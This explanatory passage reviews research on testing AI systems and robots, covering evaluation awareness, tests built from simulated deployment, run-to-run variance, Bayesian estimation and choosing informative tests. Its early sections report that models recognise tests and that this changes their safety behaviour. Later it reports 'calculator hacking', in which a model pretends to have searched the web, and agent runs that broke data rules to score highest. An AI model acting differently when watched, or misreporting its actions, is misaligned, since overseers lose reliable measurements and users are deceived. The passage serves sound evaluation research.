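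*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) credits Needham and colleagues (2025) with the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The best score in 2025 was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, models that carry out tasks with tools over many steps.

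Li and colleagues gave 12 models a newer set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and found scores from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. Scores also depend on how the question is worded, and a set of questions that works well for one model can understate another's score by up to 0.08. The model that wrote the transcript matters too, since conversations with Anthropic's Claude models generally looked more like real use to all the judges.

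These scores show what a model can recognize when asked, but in the middle of a task it may never consider the question. Li and colleagues therefore treat the scores as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition. This holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. Spontaneous remarks give a lower limit. They cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training.

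A model can also detect that it is being tested without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model.

There is evidence that results change when a model recognises that it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this recognition has already influenced tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Researchers with access to a model's internals can control this awareness as one of the test's conditions. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or suppressing the internal signal for "this is a test" changed how safely a model behaved. Testers without that access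 need tests that the model can't recognise.

### Tests built from ordinary use

One way to get such tests is to start from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how they do this at OpenAI. They take a random sample of conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and let the new model write the next reply.

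They then asked GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations and 5.12% of the simulated ones. The model relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

This was the easiest case for the simulation, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had started itself. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of a conversation, the original model's style still affected the verdict, so conversations started by a very different model may not pass as easily.

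Because the sample reflects recent use, the results need no reweighting unless usage changes. Williams and colleagues used them to predict how often new models would misbehave after release. For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for prompts chosen for their difficulty. Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

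The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that responded differently, and not to changes in what users asked. Realistic messages are therefore not enough if the rest of the situation is artificial.

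Testing with old conversations is more realistic, but the tester can no longer create rare situations at will. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at behaviour that occurs about once in 200,000 messages, and recommends keeping purpose-built tests for rarer failures. Old conversations also can't show what people will ask of a model with new abilities.

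### When a condition is not what the tester thinks

A tester can also be wrong about a condition it believes it controls. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that some tests it had believed were offline were connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic also did not know how often the conditions that produced harmful behaviour in its follow-up tests occur in real use.

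In the dish-carrying example, suppose one in five runs labelled "dry" took place on a floor still wet from the previous test. The tester would then measure a success rate of 84% on dry floors instead of 95%, and its estimate for the home where the floor is dry 90% of the time would fall from 89.5% to 79.6%. More runs mislabelled in the same way would only make the tester more confident in the wrong figure. The tester would do better to check the floor before every run and record its condition, even after just drying it.

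## How are outcomes that vary from run to run modelled?

Even if the tester checks the floor before every run, the dish-carrying robot may cross a dry floor safely in seven runs and slip in three. The tester then has to work out why the results differ and how much it can learn from ten runs about the robot's true success rate.

### Three sources of variation

Some of the variation comes from chance within the subject. Motors and grippers never move exactly the same way twice, and a language model picks its words partly at random. Some comes from errors in sensing or grading, as when the robot delivers a plate safely but the camera registers a drop. The rest comes from unrecorded conditions that affect the result.

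An unrecorded condition can make results look random, as ball size did at first for Khadke and Veloso's tester. Suppose a robot always lifts light parcels and never heavy ones, and the two kinds arrive in equal numbers and random order. If the tester doesn't record weight, the results look like coin tosses, and its capability model will estimate a success rate of about 50%. That rate predicts the total number of successful lifts well but is wrong for every parcel. Once the tester records weight, the model has one row for light parcels, with a success probability of 1, and one for heavy parcels, with a probability of 0, which together explain all the variation.

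A tester without a scale can still discover that a relevant factor is missing by giving the robot the same parcel ten times. A robot that succeeded at random half the time would produce ten identical results in only one of every 512 sets of ten, on average, whereas this robot always does. The tester then knows that some difference between the parcels affects the result and can look for it.

Grading errors, like mislabelled floors, make a success rate wrong however many runs the tester makes. If the robot lifts 90% of parcels and the camera misjudges one result in 20, the recorded rate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%. The tester can correct the figure if it checks a sample of results by hand to learn the camera's error rates:

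true rate = (recorded rate − false passes) / (1 − false passes − false failures)

Here that is (0.86 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 90%.

Errors can also affect a task on every run. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used programming test, are broken. Some reject correct programs for ignoring details that the instructions never mentioned, and others pass incomplete ones. Repeating a broken task may give consistent results that reveal little about the system being tested. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken.

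Hidden conditions can also affect a language model's output. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely word, but in practice its answers still vary. According to the company Thinking Machines, quoted in Willison (2025), this happens because a server processes requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, slightly changes the result of the calculation. The user cannot see the server's load, so the variation looks random.

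Other conditions are visible, but testers often leave them out of their reports. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, a model scored 6 percentage points higher on a programming test when its computer had no limits on memory and processing power than when it had strict limits. Anthropic's engineers also had the impression that scores varied with the time of day, though they didn't measure this. Ten runs on one evening could therefore give similar scores that differ from next week's, so the engineers recommend spreading runs over several times and days.

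### A microscope tip that nobody can see

In a scanning tunnelling microscope, a sharp metal tip moves just above a surface, and the electric current between them reveals individual atoms. The image depends on how the last few atoms of the tip are arranged, which no instrument reading shows directly. If the tip becomes blunt or picks up debris, the operator reshapes it with voltage pulses or by pressing it gently into the surface. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave this job to language-model agents that could operate the microscope and see its images.

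One agent applied two identical pulses, each of 5 volts for a millisecond. The first left the tip with a cluster of several points, and the second sharpened it. The log lists these as two runs of the same test with opposite results, although the second pulse acted on a tip that the first had reshaped. Because every pulse alters the tip, nobody can repeat the test from the same starting state to find out how much of the difference was chance.

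The agents handled this by taking a new image after each step and changing their plans when the image showed an unexpected result. Two agents using different language models produced usable tips without human help, one in 71 minutes and the other in 116.

The agents had more trouble with unexpected conditions. Cheng and colleagues deliberately bent one tip without telling the agent. It noticed current spikes over smooth areas and suspected a second point on the tip, but it never worked out that the tip was bent, and the readings may not have been enough to show it. In another run, the agent found no clean surface and suggested replacing the tip. After a person turned the sample to expose a fresh area, the agent finished in 29 minutes with one mild adjustment, so the tip had probably already been nearly ready.

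The motor that moves the tip across the sample also jammed. The agent noticed a problem but guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal and onto the glue around it. It later realised that its log listed the moves it had ordered, which might not be the moves the motor had made. Even after the operator told the agent about the jam and raised the motor's voltage, 6,000 steps moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres.

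In two other runs, the agent knew about the jam from the start. The agent using Claude Opus 5 made short moves, checked each one and succeeded. The agent using a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, had the same instructions but went back to long moves and failed. Each model had only one run, so some of the difference could be luck too.

### Turning counts into beliefs

Once the tester has recorded the conditions it can, it treats the remaining variation as chance and estimates the probability of each outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, it can express its beliefs about the success rate p as a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. The tester starts with a uniform prior, a = 1 and b = 1, which makes every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each success then adds one to a, and each failure adds one to b.

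The counts are enough because the probability of any particular sequence of s successes and f failures is pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ, whatever their order. Multiplying the flat prior by this expression gives the shape of the posterior. Its mean and standard deviation are

mean = a / (a + b)

standard deviation = √(ab / ((a + b)²(a + b + 1)))

Seven successes in ten runs give Beta(8, 4), with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.13. Seventy in a hundred give Beta(71, 31), with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.045. Ten times as many runs therefore cut the standard deviation to about a third. After ten runs, the tester can be 95% sure that the true rate is between 0.39 and 0.89, and after a hundred, that it is between 0.60 and 0.78.

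The first mean is 0.67 rather than 0.70 because the prior acts like one extra success and one extra failure, which Tong and Koller call "imaginary samples". These keep the tester from concluding too much from a few lucky runs. For example, ten successes in ten runs give a mean of 0.92, which still leaves some chance of failure. A prior with large counts takes much more data to shift. If the tester starts from Beta(100, 100) and the robot's true success rate is 0.9, 180 successes in 200 runs raise the mean only to 0.70.

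The Dirichlet distribution extends this to outcomes with more than two categories by keeping a count for each. Here is an invented example of 20 attempts to shelve a glass:

| Outcome | Prior count | Times seen | New count | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass on the shelf | 1 | 16 | 17 | 0.74 |
| Glass left in the rack | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.17 |
| Glass dropped | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.09 |

Half of the final count for a dropped glass comes from the prior. A tester with good reason to think drops are rare should start that count lower, and the starting value can be a fraction such as 0.1.

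Measurements such as times and distances need other distributions:

| Outcome | Example | Distribution of results | Tester's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Whether the robot lifts a parcel | One success probability | Beta |
| One of several categories | What happens to the glass | One probability per category | Dirichlet |
| A number scattered evenly around an average | How far left or right of the target a ball goes | Normal, with a mean and a spread | Normal for the mean if the spread is known, normal-gamma if it isn't |
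| A positive number that is occasionally very large | Time taken to carry a plate | Lognormal, meaning that the logarithm is normal | As above, applied to the logarithms |

A normal distribution is a poor choice when results fall into separate groups. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can use business software. On one expense-claim task, Google's Gemini scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70 in three runs. The average, 0.30, is far from all three scores. A better model would treat the chance of getting past a difficult step separately from the score that follows. The same applies when some runs never finish and so have no score.

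### What more tests can and cannot remove

More tests make the tester surer of the success rate, but they don't make the next attempt predictable. Statisticians call uncertainty about the rate epistemic, or reducible, and the variation that remains when the rate is known aleatoric, or irreducible. For a yes-or-no outcome, the variance of the next result is the sum of the two:

| Evidence | Total variance | From not knowing the rate | From chance |
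|---|---|---|---|
| None (uniform prior) | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 7 successes in 10 | 0.222 | 0.017 | 0.205 |
| 70 successes in 100 | 0.212 | 0.002 | 0.210 |

Before the first test, a third of the variance comes from not knowing the rate. After a hundred tests, that share falls to 1%, and further tests would hardly improve a prediction of the next one.

Whether chance is irreducible depends on what the tester records. For the parcel robot, the variance stays at 0.25 until the tester records weight, then drops to zero. A large share in the last column may therefore mean that the subject is erratic or that the model leaves out a condition that affects the outcome.

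In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured a continuous outcome. They had AI agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late, and scored each finished program by the chance that it ranked a late flight above a punctual one. They ran six pairings of an agent program and a language model 52 times each. This gave each pairing's average score to within about 0.003, but scores from single runs of a typical pairing still had a standard deviation of 0.0107.

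### Once, or every time

Whether a subject "can do" a task depends on how many tries it gets and how many must succeed. If each try succeeds 70% of the time, independently of the others, the chances are these:

| Tries | At least one success | Every try succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 34.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 16.8% |
| 10 | 99.999% | 2.8% |

Researchers who test language models use pass@k for the chance that a system succeeds in at least one of k tries, and pass^k for the chance that it succeeds in all k. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one good answer is enough, and pass^k for agents that deal with customers, who expect the same service every time. Pass@k is also of little use when a failed try does damage, such as breaking a glass.

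For repeated attempts to help, someone also has to recognise the good one. In the flight experiment, picking the best of three attempts that followed the rules raised the typical score by 0.0081, most of a standard deviation. But ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on data, including the seven with the highest scores, so choosing by score alone would have favoured rule-breaking runs.

The table above assumes that every try has the same chance of success. Three tries at a single parcel of unknown weight would give the parcel robot a 50% chance of at least one success and a 50% chance of three, because the tries succeed or fail together. A language-model agent's tries at the same task are also linked, but less strongly. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that one agent solved 34.4% of a set of programming tasks on an average run. If every task had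 that chance, five tries would include a success 88% of the time, and all five would succeed 0.5% of the time. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

### How much language-model agents vary

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs by testing 12 combinations of model, agent program and temperature ten times each on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst of the ten scores for a combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation. Most runs diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one run, for example, a model planned to "search" for a piece of code, and in another it planned to "check" the source. It then looked in different places in the two runs and solved the task in only one of them.

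*WatchPoint* (2026) accidentally includes the same kind of repeated run. Its two set-ups were identical until after an agent's first attempt, yet the result of that attempt differed on 113 of 980 web-programming tasks, even at temperature 0.

The variation is even larger when the work is long and specialised. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find and run published scientific models. They varied the instructions, the time limit and other settings, and ran each configuration five times. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. Even among serious attempts, differences between repeats of the same configuration accounted for 53.9% of the variance in scores, and differences between configurations accounted for the other 46.1%. Averaging five runs cuts the variance between repeats to a fifth, so differences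 between configurations then explain about 81% of the variance in the averaged scores.

The intraclass correlation is the share of variance in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between repeated runs of the same task. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) used it in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* to separate differences in task difficulty from an agent's inconsistency. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, difficulty explained between 30% and 77% of the variance, depending on the model. The number of repeats a tester needs therefore depends on both the system being tested and the task.

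Small differences between subjects take many runs to detect. A common approximation is

runs per subject = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. In the programming study, where the standard deviation was typically 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of the whole test, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. In the flight experiment, telling two agents apart on the same model would have taken between 39 and 113 runs of each. With three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

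### Repeat a test or run a new one?

For an overall success rate, a new task is usually worth more than a repeat. If the tester runs each of N tasks K times, then

variance of the average = (variance between tasks) / N + (variance between runs) / (N × K)

Adding new tasks reduces the error from variation both between tasks and between runs, while repeating the same tasks reduces only the error from variation between runs. Suppose the variance is 0.12 between tasks and 0.09 between runs. With 300 runs available, trying 100 tasks three times each gives a standard error of 3.9 percentage points, and trying 300 tasks once each gives 2.6. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found a similar gap in practice, where making every call three times led to errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that added new items first.

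Repeats are more useful when the tester compares two subjects on the same tasks. A hard task is usually hard for both, so differences in difficulty largely cancel, leaving mostly variation between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models solve about half of them, a tester who ignores the fact that both models faced the same problems needs a gap of 11 points to call the difference significant. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over repeats reduces this to 2 to 4 points.

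A tester also needs some repeats to know how precise an estimate is. If 70% of tasks pass in one run each, the subject may always pass the same 70%, or it may pass every task 70% of the time. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider a tester who is limited to 1,100 runs and wants to estimate the average result of five planned runs on each of 880 programming tasks. The tester runs every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. If the paired results rarely disagree, the tester can justify a narrower margin of error. Compared with picking the 1,100 runs at random, this plan gave narrower margins on average for 15 of 16 model configurations, typically by 30.6%.

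A capability model must give a probability for each situation, not just an accurate average. But *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) argues that repeating every test the same number of times wastes runs on situations where the result never changes. In *AgentLens* (2026), one agent attempted 32 programming tests five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16, so those 16 are the obvious ones to repeat.

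Five passes don't prove that a test is safe to skip. A subject that succeeds on 90% of runs has a 59% chance of passing all five. With a uniform prior, five successes in five runs give a posterior mean success rate of 0.86, and it would take 18 successes in a row to reach 0.95.

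## How does the tester decide which test to run next?

A simple rule is to run the test whose outcome is hardest to predict. This keeps the tester away from tasks the subject always passes, but a tester that followed it would keep flipping a coin it already knows is fair and learn nothing.

The rule of choosing the least predictable test works only when chance contributes the same amount of uncertainty to every test, according to Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. The least predictable test is then the one the tester knows least about. If some tests are noisier than others, a program that follows the rule can keep choosing the noisiest ones.

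### Expected information gain

The solution is to subtract the uncertainty that would remain even if the tester knew the subject perfectly:

expected information gain = H(outcome) − average of H(outcome, given the true probabilities)

The average runs over the tester's current beliefs about what the true probabilities are. Here are three cases, in nats:

| What the tester believes | Entropy of the outcome | Expected remaining entropy | Expected information gain |
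|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| The coin lands heads either 10% or 90% of the time, with equal odds | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| The robot waters the plant successfully either 50% or 90% of the time, with equal odds | 0.611 | 0.509 | 0.102 |

The two coins are equally unpredictable, but only the biased one is worth flipping. The tester learns more from the watering test than from flipping the fair coin, even though the watering test's result is easier to predict.

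The tester can also calculate the gain from its beliefs instead of from the outcome. Before flipping the biased coin, it has 0.693 nats of uncertainty about which way the coin leans. After one flip it is 90% sure, which leaves 0.325 nats, so the gain is again 0.368. The two calculations always agree, but Houlsby and colleagues recommend starting from the outcome because it is usually easier. A model may have thousands of unknown numbers, while a test has only a few possible outcomes, and the tester doesn't have to work out new beliefs for every result of every test it considers. They call the method "Bayesian active learning by disagreement" because the best tests are those for which the remaining candidates make confident but conflicting predictions.

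The unknown can be anything the tester has beliefs about, such as which of two models is right or how a subject's ability compares with the difficulty of a test item. Lindley, who brought information theory into experimental design, suggested that the experimenter keep running the most informative experiment until the total information reaches an amount fixed in advance, as *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) recounts.

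### Which situations are worth learning about

Expected information gain treats everything the tester might learn as equally valuable, including facts about situations that almost never arise. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) tested a program that used this score to choose examples from a pool. Its predictions got worse as the pool grew, because larger pools contained more unusual examples and the program chose them. A tester using this score on a household robot might likewise spend its time learning how the robot carries objects it will rarely encounter, such as a tuba.

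Tong and Koller avoid this by scoring each test by how much it should improve the predictions the model will have to make. Khadke and Veloso used this rule for NAO.

The derivation starts with one row of the table and a yes-or-no outcome. Let p be the true success rate, which the tester doesn't know, and m the average of its beliefs, which it writes in the table. The error in the row is KL(p‖m). The tester can't calculate this without knowing p, so it averages the error over its beliefs. Tong and Koller call the result the risk:

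risk = average of KL(p‖m) = H(m) − average of H(p)

H(m) is the entropy of the outcome of a run that succeeds with probability m. The right-hand side is the expected information gain from one more run in that row, so the row's expected error equals that gain. To get the risk of the whole table, the tester multiplies each row's risk by how often that row's situation occurs and adds up the results.

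The tester runs the test with the lowest expected posterior risk. This is the risk that would remain after the test, averaged over the test's possible results.

Calculating this for every candidate sounds laborious, but most of the terms cancel when the tester sets every variable that points to the outcome. The test changes only one row, so the other rows drop out. The average of H(p) drops out too, because a test doesn't change, on average, how much of the uncertainty the tester puts down to chance. The expected fall in risk is then

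gain = P(situation) × [H(m) − average of H(m after the test)]

Tong and Koller illustrate the rule with a common situation that the tester knows well and one a hundred times rarer that it knows nothing about. Its beliefs have counts of 100 and 100 in the common situation, and 1 and 1 in the rare one. If the common situation makes up 10% of everyday use, the figures are these:

| | Rare situation | Common situation |
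|---|---|---|
| Counts of successes and failures | 1, 1 | 100, 100 |
| Share of everyday use | 0.1% | 10% |
| Expected error in the row | 0.193 | 0.0025 |
| Expected fall after one more test | 0.0566 | 0.0000124 |
| The same fall, multiplied by share of use | 0.0000566 | 0.00000124 |

Testing the rare situation is worth about 46 times more than testing the common one, because the common row already has 200 counts and one more test would hardly improve it. The rare row contributes less to the model's total error. Multiplied by share of use, its expected error is 0.00019, compared with 0.00025 for the common row.

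For yes-or-no outcomes, the rule comes close to a much simpler formula, in which n is the sum of a row's two counts:

gain ≈ P(situation) × 0.5 / (n + 1)²

If one situation is 100 times more common than another, a tester that follows this rule for long enough will test it about ten times as often. If all situations are equally common, as in the comparison with NAO, the tester mostly just tests them in turn.

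The success rate hardly affects the gain, even though tasks with mixed results may seem the obvious ones to repeat, because KL divergence penalises a given error more heavily when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. If the tester used the squared error in the success rate instead, another run of a task that the robot passes half the time would bring about five times the gain of another run of one it passes 95% of the time, given equal numbers of runs. Squared error might be preferable for getting an accurate overall success rate, but someone worried about rare failures would have reason to keep KL divergence.

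Bickford Smith and colleagues later proposed a score for how much a test should reduce uncertainty about the outcome in a situation drawn at random from those of interest. The score equals Tong and Koller's gain when every row of the table has to be learned separately, but it also works when situations are related. For example, if an owner won't let a robot practise on the wedding china, the tester can pick the cheap plates whose results would be most informative about how the robot would handle the china. In the researchers' experiments, this score often led to notably better predictions than plain information gain, especially when most of the available examples were irrelevant.

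### How well Tong and Koller's rule worked

Tong and Koller proved that their tester's estimates of a variable's table converge on the true probabilities if, at every step, at least one available test can update that table, and if the true outcomes are not deterministic. Without such a guarantee, a tester that chooses its own data could neglect part of the table forever and remain wrong about it. Intuitively, their tester avoids this because each test lowers the value of further tests in the same row, so a neglected row eventually becomes the best choice.

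Besides Alarm, Tong and Koller compared their rule with random sampling on two smaller networks, Asia (eight variables) and Cancer (five). The program could set two variables in Asia and one in Cancer. To simulate fairly good starting knowledge, they built the program's prior from a few hundred samples of the true network. The tests chosen by the rule again led to substantially more accurate models than random sampling did.

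In the Asia network, one of the controllable variables is whether a patient smokes, and half the patients originally do. When Tong and Koller raised the share to 90%, which made non-smokers rare, choosing tests helped more.

With a weak uniform prior, the benefit was still significant on Asia but only marginal on the other two. Tong and Koller suggest that chance may have hidden the difference, because the two testers learned from different samples. The cause could also be a shortcut the program takes when it controls only some of the variables. It calculates as if a single result barely changes its estimate of how common each situation is, which is less accurate when the prior is weak.

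Choosing tests did worse than random sampling in one kind of case, when the prior was confident but wrong about common situations and uncertain but right about rare ones. Suppose the true success rate is 90% in the common situation from the table and 50% in the rare one. The tester's expected error for the common situation is 0.0025 nats, but the actual error is 0.368. It therefore runs about its first 18 tests on the rare situation, where its estimate was already correct. Random sampling would run nearly all of those tests on the common situation and begin to correct the mistake.

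Tong and Koller consider this unlikely in practice, since experts usually know the common cases best. That seems reasonable for a new robot. But after months of testing, a software update could change how a robot handles everyday objects and leave the tester with this kind of prior.

### Looking more than one test ahead

Tong and Koller's tester chooses each test as if it were the last, which researchers call a greedy or myopic approach. Planning a whole sequence of tests, including how to respond to each result, quickly becomes impractical. In ball kicking, with 18 settings and four outcomes per kick, five kicks have almost two billion possible combinations of settings and outcomes.

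The greedy approach is often good enough. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, review the case in which the tester wants to identify one of n equally likely candidates and each candidate fully determines the result of every test. Choosing tests by information gain then takes, on average, at most ln(n) + 1 times as many tests as the best plan, which is about four times as many for 20 candidates.

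This guarantee can fail when results are noisy, or when the tester only needs to know which group the true candidate belongs to. Golovin and colleagues show that greedy information gain can then use on the order of n/log n times as many tests as the best plan, because it can overlook tests that are informative only in combination. Suppose an owner wants to know whether two robots run the same software, and each robot is equally likely to run version A or version B, independently of the other. Checking one robot leaves the odds of a match at fifty-fifty, so its expected information gain is zero, even though checking both would answer the question.

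To fix this, Golovin and colleagues count the pairs of candidates that imply different answers to the owner's question. Here there are four candidates (AA, AB, BA and BB) and four such pairs, each combining one "same" candidate with one "different" candidate. If the first robot turns out to run version A, that rules out BA and BB and leaves only the pair AA and AB. The first check eliminates three of the four pairs, so a tester that scores tests this way will run it. This method is still greedy, but the testing it requires is never more than a logarithmic factor above what the best plan requires.

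*The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning* (Mussmann, 2026) proves a bound for models in which the outcome is a weighted sum of the conditions plus noise. In these models, the greedy approach leaves at most (h + 1.582) times the error of the best plan with the same number of tests. Here h is the largest ratio, among the available tests, of the variance in a test's result due to the tester's prior uncertainty to the variance due to noise. If the standard deviation from prior uncertainty is twice that from noise, h is 4 and the bound is about 5.6 times the best plan's error.

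When tests are very precise, the bound is loose, and Mussmann constructed cases in which the greedy approach actually performs badly. When h is 1,000, the greedy approach leaves about 200 times as much error as the best plan, because it measures four unknown quantities one by one, when measuring four combinations of them would be far more precise in the end.

### Tests that cannot be undone

A greedy tester can also make later tests impossible. In *Learning controllable dynamics through informative exploration* by Loxley and Sommer (2025), a simulated tester explores a system with two states and two commands. One command leaves the system where it is. The other moves it from state one to state two, and neither command can move it back. The tester scores each command using the part of Tong and Koller's formula in square brackets, and at first the two commands score the same. The greedy tester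 happened to choose the irreversible one first, so it never learned what the other command does in state one. Even a tester that picked commands at random did better, because it stayed in state one slightly longer on average.

One tester had 20 steps and simulated the consequences of each choice through the last step. It spent the first six steps in state one and then moved. Loxley and Sommer also embedded these two states in a system of 100 and used the learned models to plan a task that involved leaving state one. The look-ahead tester's model led to the best plan, with a cost of 2, while the greedy and random testers' models led to a plan with a cost of 100.

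In *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration*, Loxley (2025) found a simpler remedy that worked well in several small systems. The tester still chooses greedily, but it cannot use commands that lead into a trap until a set time has passed. Simulations determine the best time. A robot's tester could likewise save any test that might break the robot for the end.

Another option is to plan in advance. *MD-BED* (2026) describes Deep Adaptive Design, in which researchers train a neural network to choose sequences of tests that yield the most total information. Once trained, the network can pick each test almost immediately.

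### When the tester must build an instrument first

Sometimes the best next step is to make new tests possible rather than to run one. Building a microscope, for example, reveals nothing about a cell but allows new measurements of it. Hassoon and Dredze (2026) study these "constructive" steps in *Capability-Gated Planning*. They use "capability" to mean anything the tester must acquire before it can run a certain test, such as an instrument, a calibrated procedure or access to data, rather than what the subject can do.

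Suppose a tester wants to know which of two control programs a robot is running. Watching the robot do one task uses 1 unit of resources and points to the right program 51% of the time. An instrument could identify the program conclusively, but the tester would need 3 units to assemble it, 3 more to calibrate it, and then 1 to take a reading.

The instrument route costs 7 units in total. The tester would need to watch about 3,300 tasks on average to become 95% sure by watching alone. A greedy tester still chooses to watch, because watching one task has an expected information gain of 0.0002 nats and assembling the instrument has a gain of zero. Dividing the gain by the cost doesn't help, because zero divided by any cost is still zero. Looking two steps ahead doesn't help either, because the instrument gives no information until the third step.

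With three steps of lookahead the tester would choose the instrument, but another case might need four. Hassoon and Dredze prove that, for any fixed number of steps, a tester that values actions only by the information available within those steps can use arbitrarily many times the minimum resources needed. If the test that uses fewer resources mixes the answer with an unknown factor, the tester may never become confident enough, however often it runs that test.

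Their remedy, CG-Plan, estimates how much it will cost to finish:

cost to finish = cost of the missing tools + evidence still needed / evidence per unit of cost

CG-Plan also estimates the cost of answering the question directly, without new tools, and uses whichever figure is lower. It then adds each action's cost to the estimated cost of finishing afterwards and chooses the action with the lowest total. In the example, assembling the instrument costs 3 units and finishing afterwards costs 4, for a total of 7. Watching one task costs 1 unit, but finishing afterwards still costs about 7, for a total of about 8. CG-Plan therefore assembles the instrument.

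Hassoon and Dredze tested this on simulated logic circuits, where the tester had to work out the function of a component deep inside each circuit. Measuring the circuit's terminals used little of the tester's 30-unit budget, but the component had only a faint effect on those measurements. To measure closer to the component, the tester had to build two tools in order, using 3 units for each. CG-Plan found the right function in all 100 circuits and used 9.2 units on average. A greedy tester using expected information gain never built a tool and failed in all 100.

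The result depended on how faint the trace was. When the terminals carried a stronger trace, the greedy tester succeeded every time and did so more efficiently than CG-Plan, which sometimes built tools it didn't need. Looking ahead worked only if the tester looked at least one more step ahead than the number of tools required, and each additional step multiplied the number of possibilities it had to examine by about 11.

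Adding some random choices to another short-sighted tester did not reliably fix the problem. With a very faint trace and 64 useless tools available per level, this tester built 24 tools on average and failed in all ten runs, even with a budget of 300. A general-purpose search program reliably found the right sequence when it could simulate 300 sequences before each decision. With five tools to build, it needed to simulate 3,000.

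Both that program and CG-Plan started with information on which tools each measurement required. Hassoon and Dredze acknowledge that a real tester may not have this information. They also acknowledge that they built their circuits to expose the problem, so the results don't show how often it arises in real research.

Carrying a NAO robot to a sand pitch reveals nothing about what it can do, but it lets the tester try 18 new combinations of direction, position and ball size. A tester that counts the full effort of the move against each sand test separately may never go there, even though one trip would be enough for all of them.

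## What if a single test has to be a whole plan of action?

A person can set up a test for a NAO robot by standing it on sand and putting a ball at its feet, but a robot that serves in a cafe has to set up many of its own test conditions. To test whether it can load a plate into the dishwasher, the tester must first get it to pick up a plate and drive to the dishwasher, and either step may fail. The test therefore becomes a plan with several commands and instructions for what to do if one fails.

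*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) describes QACE (Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation), a tester that writes such plans. It tests planning agents, which take a command such as "pick up the can" and work out the movements themselves. QACE starts with only the names of the commands, which the paper calls "capabilities". It has to learn when each command works and what it may do, in terms the owner understands.

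### Rules instead of tables

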